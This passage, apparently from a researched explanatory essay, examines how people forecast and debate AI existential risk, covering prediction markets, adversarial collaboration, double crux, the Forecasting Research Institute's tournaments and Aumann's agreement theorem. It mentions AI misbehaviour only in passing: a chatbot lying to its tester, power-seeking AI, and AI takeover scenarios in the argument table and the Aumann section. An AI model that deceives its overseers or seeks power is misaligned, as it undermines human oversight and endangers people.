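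The creator of one Manifold market plans to settle it by polling experts in 2100, possibly including superintelligent ones, on what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction or worse from AI before 2075. Both buyers and sellers can collect, because the market settles only if people are still around. But everyone polled will live in a world where the catastrophe did not happen, which may lead them to underestimate the earlier risk. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders.

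### What the live questions showed by late 2026

Metaculus forecasters earn scores instead of money. The site's most popular question about human extinction is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which opened in 2017. It covers every cause and closes on 2 January 2100. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, also on Metaculus, is much less popular. The largest Manifold market of this kind appears in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists markets by their creators. Another market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, counts only deaths from AI behaviour that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted.

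| Question | Forecast | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: extinction from any cause before 2100 | 1% | about 1,800 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: extinction five years after AGI | Median 1.0%, mean 13.2% | 70 | October 2024 |
| Manifold: AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Manifold: rogue AI causes a million deaths before 2100 | 78% | 8 | February 2026 |

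The Manifold price for extinction by AI is 14 times the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause, though AI can't be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together. The crowds and dates differ, but incentives probably explain more of the gap. A Metaculus forecaster who writes 1% can't lose points by being wrong, because extinction would leave nobody to deduct them. One reader of the Polymarket proposal reports that some traders bet against extinction because it is "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". On Manifold, betting against extinction at a price of 86% ties up play money until 2100 for a gain of 0.2% a year, and users can't turn that money into cash. So the price can stay wherever enthusiasts put it. Scrooge McDuck says that such markets "trade more like opinion polls", which seems right, and a poll of 814 self-selected enthusiasts is worse than the surveys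 of AI researchers.

The Metaculus question on AGI is the most informative of the four because it gives both a mean and a median. At least half of the 70 forecasters gave 1% or less. For the mean to reach 13.2%, the others must have averaged at least 25%, which was the concerned camp's initial median in 2023. The site's headline forecast of 1% doesn't show this split.

Small differences in the settlement rules also affect the price. In September 2024 Manifold had two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. One stood at 7%. The other, whose creator had promised to cancel it in 2027, stood at 12%. Cancelling a market returns everyone's stake, so people could bet on doom there without losing anything, which may explain the higher price. Many markets on AI doom are also illiquid, according to the list *AI Doom Markets*, so a single small trade can move the price a long way.

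Most real-money trading is on subjects other than extinction. Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars of trades a month, according to Asterisk (2026). *Mantic Monday*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts sports at 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's. The AI questions that attract money tend to be about AI companies. In November 2026, traders had exchanged about $319,000 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* and considered $1.5 to $1.75 trillion the most likely range. A month earlier, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported the odds of a crash by December.

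Prediction markets on disasters can attract money if they will resolve soon. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year at 19%, and later at 5%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) gives the market's volume as about $14 million, more than 40 times that of the Anthropic market.

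The Forecasting Research Institute instead uses a dashboard on which several leading AI models continually forecast catastrophic risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents these forecasts alongside its expert panel's estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A model doesn't need a payout in 2100 to answer, so neither obstacle applies. But models trained on much the same text will share many errors, like the simulated experts in the studies of cyberattack risk, and they don't lose money for those errors as traders in a market would.

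*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests spending $100 million to put $1 million of trading funds behind each of 100 AI questions on Polymarket, though it describes smaller grants to forecasting groups as a more efficient option. For events in the next few years, such a subsidy would probably make prices more accurate, because it would give skilled traders money to win. It would not help to price the risk of extinction, because traders would not be alive to collect their winnings, however large.

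## How does an adversarial collaboration work?

Unlike traders in a prediction market, opponents in an adversarial collaboration have to explain their reasoning to each other.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and spent years promoting it. Kahneman's lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* traces it to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were both studying. Kahneman would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view, and he called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

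Neither of them was being dishonest. The extra assumption that would rescue a theory from a bad result is hard to think of before an experiment, when people reason forwards from the theory to a prediction. It is much easier to find afterwards, when they can work backwards from the result.

### The 2001 project

The best-known early example is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). It concerned the conjunction fallacy, which may also have raised some of the answers in the AI Impacts survey. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible.

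The fallacy also appeared when Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups how many women like Linda fitted each description. Ralph Hertwig blamed the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, and someone who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way makes no mistake by giving a higher number than for bank tellers. Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, collected the data.

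| Average estimate, out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | Tellers "and" feminists | Tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one unrelated category to estimate as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2: no unrelated categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3: five unrelated categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman, since the effect was just as large with Hertwig's wording. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated category, and the effect disappeared with his wording. Kahneman proposed adding several unrelated categories, and the effect returned. Each man's follow-up experiment supported his position, which fits Kahneman's later view that bias enters when researchers choose which experiment to run. If either had worked alone, he could have published a clear result supporting his own theory.

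Hertwig and Kahneman did not end up agreeing. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override the intuition behind it. But Kahneman wrote that two of the experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out.

The three also had to correct their claim that the method was new. They acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had tested their rival views about goal-setting in joint experiments with Edwin Locke in 1988.

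### The steps

The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania now promotes the method among social scientists. Philip Tetlock, who identified superforecasters in his research and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, is a leading advocate of the method.

Opponents start by describing each other's position until each side feels fairly represented. Kahneman complained that critics usually attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their target, and this step is meant to prevent that. It can also show that two people have been using the same word for different things. In *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, Clark (2022) advises opponents to keep defining the disagreement until everyone accepts the definition.

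The two sides then agree on a test and on what each possible result would mean. The 2001 protocol asks both sides to look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and to say in advance how they would interpret results they don't expect. A neutral arbiter writes these predictions down, because people misremember them. Committing in advance is the main defence against explaining away unwelcome results, but it only works if the opponents have thought of those results beforehand.

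The arbiter settles disputes about the design, controls the data, and may publish with only one opponent if the other stops cooperating. Both sides accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.

Finally, they publish together, whatever the outcome. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If the opponents still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, with a length limit so that nobody gains an advantage by writing more.

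### Do the opponents change their minds?

Kahneman expected few conversions, since he thought that people "simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers who had taken part in 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. Ten (34%) reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) reported no change, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the research team classed as complicated.

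People who reported a change said either that both sides had moved by a similar amount or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side. People whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer, or motivated reasoning may survive even under these rules. An arbiter of several projects suggested, more charitably, that the results usually showed that both sides had been exaggerating.

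Most participants found adversarial collaboration harder than ordinary research, but none thought the work was of lower quality than their other studies. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone in the sample had finished or nearly finished a project, which excluded people whose collaborations collapsed. Isch and colleagues also relied on participants' memories of their beliefs, and two of the three researchers are prominent advocates of the method. Asking participants for a probability before and after each project would give better evidence.

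### A test that everyone accepts may test very little

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some thought so, others expected no difference, and a third group expected rigidity at both political extremes.

They began by listing 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. Each opponent assessed every measure, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. In two studies, a total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read about research supporting the statements, and rated them again. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. Across both studies, participants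 who were one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less on average, and those who were more extreme moved between 1.0 and 1.5 points less.

All the opponents accepted these figures, but the figures didn't settle the dispute. Believers in conservative rigidity can point out that the difference went the same way in both studies, while believers in symmetry can point out that it was close to zero. The team had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would matter. The symmetry camp would have won if they had agreed to ignore anything under three points, and lost if they had agreed to count any reliable difference. In another recent collaboration, *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, one side registered in advance that 20% support for restrictions would count as a problem, while admitting that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. An arbitrary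 threshold seems better than none, because the opponents have to argue about it before they know whom it will help.

The choice of measure also had a drawback, because someone who thinks conservatives are rigid in one of the 43 other senses has no reason to give up that view.

This problem is worse in research on consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared two theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network of neurons can influence itself. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front.

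Advocates of integrated information theory and workspace theory agreed on pass and fail criteria in advance, and neutral teams ran the study. The teams recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The researchers found no sustained synchronisation, and the second burst was generally missing.

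Neither camp had to give up its theory. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so the opponents tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change those claims and keep the core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

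In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) explain why this tends to happen. To separate several theories, a test must be one they all make predictions about, and the only such predictions available may be peripheral to the theories. Their collaboration, which compares three theories, therefore runs several experiments, each aimed at the central claims of one theory. Advocates also state how confident they are in each prediction, and the organisers plan to combine the results with Bayesian statistics.

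An advocate's confidence can affect how far a result shifts the odds between two theories. In a simplified example, one theory's advocate gives a result a 90% chance and the rival gives it 40%. If the result occurs, the odds shift towards the first theory by a factor of 2.25 (0.9 / 0.4). If it doesn't, they shift towards the rival by a factor of 6 (0.6 / 0.1). The more confident advocate therefore risks a larger shift against their theory. An advocate whose theory barely bears on the question can indicate this by giving a probability near 50%.

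Adversarial collaborations take years and a lot of money, an objection raised in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, and there are more than two dozen theories of consciousness to compare. The work also tends to continue. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

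### Using AI to set up the collaboration

Language models might reduce the work in the early steps. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them in a dispute about how people judge the make-up of a crowd, described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

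The models extracted each camp's claims from the debate, organised them, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers then refined the drafts into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. The extra overestimation did occur, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

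This is a better outcome than most earlier projects achieved, but the models may not be the reason. The dispute was narrow, a single experiment could answer it, and Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one run without AI. They suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer, which would make the process seem fairer. In a dispute about AI risk, at least one side might reasonably object to an observer built by an AI company.

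### Double crux

Two people can try a smaller version of adversarial collaboration in an afternoon with a technique called double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, developed the technique, which spread through the rationalist community, a mostly online movement of people trying to reason better.

The two people first turn their disagreement into a specific claim. Suppose Erin thinks that governments should license the training of the most powerful AI models, and Frank thinks they should not. Each then looks for their cruxes. Erin finds that she would stop supporting licensing if she no longer believed that such models will help amateurs make dangerous pathogens. Frank finds that he would support licensing if he came to believe this. They have found a double crux, a question they disagree about and on which both of their conclusions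 depend.

They then leave licensing aside and repeat the process with the new question. Erin and Frank might find that they really disagree about whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory more than a search engine does. Someone could test that by randomly assigning novices to use one tool or the other.

Double crux is quick because it has no arbiter, written predictions or joint paper, but this also means nothing stops either person from explaining away an unwelcome answer. It also depends on people knowing why they believe things. Kahneman thought that they mostly don't, and that people accept reasons because they already believe the conclusion. If he was right, Frank could lose the argument about pathogens and still oppose licensing. Many people also have no single crux, because they hold a view for several independent reasons, none of which would be enough to change their mind.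 It is more realistic to ask how far an answer would move someone, which the Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to measure.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Adversarial collaborations work best on factual questions that evidence can settle, according to Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*. They are less useful when people disagree about values or what counts as evidence. Wikipedia's *Adversarial collaboration* reports Tetlock's argument that the method is least feasible when people need it most, and most worthwhile in a "murky middle" where testing is difficult but not hopeless. The dispute over AI risk is near the difficult end of that middle. No experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the two camps disagree about how much weight theoretical arguments deserve.

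Adversarial collaborators can do without a test. Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition, while Kahneman distrusted it. They eventually agreed on three conditions under which people can trust an expert's intuition, and published a paper with "a failure to disagree" in its title. Even so, Kahneman says their basic beliefs and tastes did not change, and that Klein still enjoyed stories about stupid bureaucratic rules while he still enjoyed ones about smug experts being wrong.

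The other option is to replace the experiment with a forecast, as in the 2023 project on AI risk. The opponents look for an event that might happen within a few years, and each states what their probability of catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't. The arbiter's main job is then to word the question precisely enough that nobody can dispute the answer.

Forecasts are weaker tests than experiments. Nobody can make the forecast event happen, or rerun the world with one detail changed, as Hertwig and Kahneman could do in their experiments with the unrelated categories. Many other things also change while the opponents wait, so both sides can easily explain away an unwelcome result. And the result usually raises or lowers a probability without making either side's view untenable.

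Arithmetic also limits what a skeptic can agree to. Suppose the median skeptic of 2023, whose final forecast was 0.12%, agrees that a certain event would raise it to 20%. The skeptic can then give that event at most a 0.6% chance, because 0.6% of 20% is the whole 0.12%. A concerned participant at 20% has much more room. They could agree to drop to 0.12% if the event doesn't happen, and still think there is up to an 80% chance that it won't.

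The skeptic is therefore almost certain that an event that would raise their forecast to the concerned camp's level won't happen. If it doesn't, the skeptic's forecast barely changes. Opponents who want a test that could plausibly move both of them have to settle for a smaller shift. For example, the skeptic could give up to a 12% chance to an event that would raise their forecast only to 1%.

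## Did structured argument change minds about AI risk?

In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI to debate for weeks or months and recorded their forecasts throughout. Most participants' final forecasts were close to their initial ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on one of the risks. The institute's pages are inconsistent about the split, listing either 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse.

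*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they also offered money for predicting what other participants would say and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

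| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

The experts in the first two rows are the AI experts, and those in the last two are from every field. The rows are easy to confuse. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gives 6% and 1% as the forecasts for extinction by AI, but those are the forecasts for extinction from all causes.

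The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though participants were offered money for persuading others.

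The announcement also reports that the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of who forecasts the distant future well. But the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. In a group where most forecasts are low, people with low forecasts who assume this will be roughly right.

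### Why so few people moved

Several critics blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted being unprepared to explain to intelligent doubters why AI was underrated, after spending so much time on a forum where people took this for granted.

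Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages dwindle over the months. Laird had often changed other people's minds in conversation, and had their own changed, but could not recall this ever happening in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. A third participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the question was no longer fresh. This participant had a dozen teammates, most of them with anonymous usernames.

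The experts were also unusual. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that the experts who agreed to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to high estimates of AI risk. Nobody has tested this, although a personality questionnaire could do so easily. McCluskey's complaint about expertise seems overstated, since the organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

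Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

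This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Skeptics are also safe from embarrassment over their long-range forecasts, since a skeptic who gives 0.1% to extinction would not be around to see it happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on nearer questions, so those results don't show which group was fooling itself either.

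### A second attempt with better conditions

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test the critics' complaints. They limited it to eleven people on each side so that they could support everyone closely. They chose skeptics from the tournament who had argued well and worked well with others. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records on short-range forecasting questions, so the project was not simply a contest between forecasters and experts.

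The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Between calls, participants wrote on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy.

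Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. Four of the resulting 33 questions went on to a longer round, in which participants spent about an hour on each and wrote out their reasons.

The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, the maximum, while the median concerned participant put in 31, not far above the minimum of 24. The skeptics also had their reading list on AI risk, and the report mentions no matching list of skeptical writing for the concerned participants. The project was therefore a much better test of whether skeptics change their minds after studying the opposing case than of whether concerned people do.

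Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent "maybe 50 to 100 hours", which overstates the time the concerned group spent. He also said, correctly, that nothing suggested 1,000 hours would have brought agreement, but nothing in the project suggested that it wouldn't have, either.

### Could each side explain the other?

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

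| Argument | Whose argument | Did the other camp list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction requires many things to go wrong | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing literally everyone is very hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably keep AI under control | Skeptics | Yes |
| Nothing shows that AI would want to harm huge numbers of people | Skeptics | Only in passing |
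| 2100 is too soon | Skeptics | No |
| Survival requires many things to go right | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a new technology | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is improving fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with many different goals would seek power | Concerned | Yes |
| Making AI want what we want is hard | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

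The camps did well by this measure, properly covering nine of the twelve arguments in their summaries. Some participants clearly enjoyed the exercise, including a skeptic who, writing for the concerned camp, began a sentence with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding". The worst omission is probably the argument about timing, because the skeptics expected AI to become dangerous much later than the concerned camp did.

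The first and seventh arguments in the table show how people can understand each other and still disagree. One concerned participant summarized the skeptics' case by saying that extinction "looks conjunctive", meaning that several things would all have to happen. Their own view was that non-extinction looks conjunctive. If extinction takes ten steps and each has an even chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival takes three steps and each has a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 27%. Those results are close to the initial medians of the two camps. Both calculations are correct if the steps are independent, and each camp can follow the other's calculation while thinking that it lists the wrong steps.

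Rosenberg and colleagues call all this moderate evidence that misunderstanding does not explain the dispute. Karger went further in the interview, saying he thought one could reject that explanation, though he allowed that readers might disagree. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how similar the summaries were. A stricter test would ask outsiders to guess which summaries came from believers and which from opponents, and would count a camp as understanding the other only if the outsiders couldn't tell. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or the facts. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not.

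### How far the forecasts moved

Over the two months, the median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. How much the two groups converged depends on the scale used to measure it.

| Measure | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 10% to 18%. The odds the concerned camp gave for catastrophe were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

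Each group's share of the convergence also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group accounts for nearly all of it, because the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 points. In log-odds, the skeptics account for almost 40%. The better scale depends on the purpose. A government weighing the cost of a safety measure against the expected loss should use percentage points. Someone who wants to know how much evidence it would take to bring the camps together should use log-odds, since independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

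The medians also make the skeptics' changes look more consistent than they were. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one didn't move. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so the group didn't move in a common direction. The concerned group moved more consistently, with six of the eleven lowering their forecasts and nobody raising one. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going down would have been 1 in 64.

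### What people said had moved them

Participants explained their changes, and few of the explanations had much to do with the arguments they had heard.

| Participant | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% to 30% | Partly that public concern made a coordinated slowdown likelier |
| Concerned | 25% to 20% | Influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
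| Concerned | 21% to 18% | Further thought about regulation, which now seemed likely to help |
| Concerned | Lowered | Better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived |
| Concerned | Lowered | Shifted probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" |
| Concerned | Lowered | None given |
| Skeptic | Doubled | Most other people's forecasts were higher |
| Skeptic | Raised tenfold | Expected to revise the forecast upwards in future |

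Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the political reaction to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the project began, regulators were starting to respond, and many leading figures in the field signed a public statement about extinction risk as the project was ending. By a rough calculation from the group's published means, these three participants account for about three-quarters of the fall in its average forecast, and the one who went from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half. The project may also have contributed to the drop from 21% to 18%, since that participant said they had thought more deeply about regulation.

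The project had no control group, so the concerned group's forecasts might have fallen just as much without any discussion with skeptics. The organisers could have tested this by also asking for forecasts in April and May 2023 from a dozen similar worried people who took part in no calls or forum.

The skeptic who raised a forecast tenfold had a better reason than it may seem, because someone who expects to be more worried later, on average, should already be more worried now. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks they are equally likely to be at 2% or still at 0.1% in five years. Their forecast today should be the average, 1.05%. But this kind of change only makes a person's opinions consistent with each other, and it adds no new information about AI.

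The institute later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal Risk Analysis. Its abstract, which appears on the Wharton School's page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, describes two studies, while the 2024 report covers one. The abstract also describes the dispute as one between AI experts and expert forecasters, although two of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 project were experts on the risks. It states that "neither group changed its long-term risk estimates", while the 2024 report describes mild convergence. For the 2023 project, "neither group was persuaded" would be more accurate, because the concerned group's estimates did fall, but the participants mostly attributed this to politicians and the public.

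Structured argument seems to change minds only a little more often in ordinary scientific disputes. About a third of the scholars Isch and colleagues surveyed reported a clear change of belief on either side, and they had new experimental results to consider, while the 22 people arguing about AI had only arguments and the news.

### Should rational people end up agreeing?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes all this surprising. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, Bayesian agents must have identical probabilities if they have identical priors (starting beliefs) and common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows these things about the other, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

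Economists use this example to teach the theorem. Somebody hides a ball in one of nine boxes, each equally likely, and asks Gina and Hal for the probability that it is in box 3 or 4. Gina learns only whether it is in boxes 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Hal learns only whether it is in boxes 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups of boxes the other can tell apart. The ball is in box 1, so Gina learns that it is in boxes 1–3 and says one third, while Hal learns that it is in boxes 1–4 and says one half.

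They now take turns announcing only their probabilities. Gina can infer from Hal's "one half" that the ball is in boxes 1–4, because otherwise he would have said zero. She already knew that, so she says "one third" again. Hal learns from her repeated answer that the ball is not in box 4. If it had been, Gina would have known from the start that it was in boxes 4–6, and after hearing "one half" she would have narrowed it to box 4 and said 100%. Hal therefore moves to one third as well, and they agree without either having told the other what they saw.

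On this account, an opponent's refusal to change their mind is evidence for the opponent's view. A skeptic who sees a careful person stay at 20% after eight weeks of hearing the skeptical case should therefore become more worried, and the concerned person should become less worried on seeing the skeptic stay at 0.12%. The skeptic who doubled a forecast because the others' were higher was reasoning roughly this way, but hardly anybody else was.

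The condition that failed most clearly is identical priors, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the most problematic assumption in practice. A prior here includes both an initial guess about catastrophe and a view of how likely each piece of evidence would be if the danger were real and if it weren't. Gina and Hal agree completely about how the boxes work, and so about what every announcement means, but the two camps on AI disagree about how much weight a six-step theoretical argument deserves and what it means when a chatbot lies to its tester. Two people who both started at 5% but differed on those points could hear the same facts and end up far apart without either making a mathematical mistake.

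The camps also lacked confidence in each other's rationality. One skeptic wrote that the concerned camp spent too much time working through doom scenarios in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and cited the Y2K computer bug, which caused much alarm but little damage. A concerned participant thought the leading AI laboratories were reckless and saw little sign that anyone would restrain them. Somebody who thinks an opponent's forecast comes from their social circle won't treat it as evidence about AI. If Karger and colleagues are right that people were looking for confirmation, those people weren't the ideal reasoners the theorem assumes.

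Knowledge of each other's probabilities was the condition that came closest to holding. People could see others' forecasts on the platform and had heard the reasons in person. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that in ordinary life it is hard even to establish that another person's stated estimate is honest.

So the theorem doesn't show that either camp is irrational, but it does make it harder to avoid asking how much each side trusts the other. By the same arithmetic that limits which tests a skeptic can agree to, the median skeptic can give at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned camp's 20% is the right forecast, even after two months of finding its members mostly satisfactory to argue with. The skeptics who answered one in a million can give it at most one chance in 200,000.

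The concerned group doesn't need that much confidence. Someone could give the skeptics an even chance of being right and still be at about 10%. This doesn't make the concerned group's forecast more likely to be correct. A skeptic can reply that predictions of the end of the world have a very poor record, that people who already worry about AI are the most likely to study its risks, and that being 99.4% confident such a prediction is wrong is not unusual. That is a reasonable defence of 0.12%, but it is hard to see how it could justify one in a million, since nobody has seen the alarmed side lose nearly all of 200,000 such disputes between informed people.

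### Newcomers at a public talk

People who have not yet formed an opinion seem much easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

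Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 20–40%, for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

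| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

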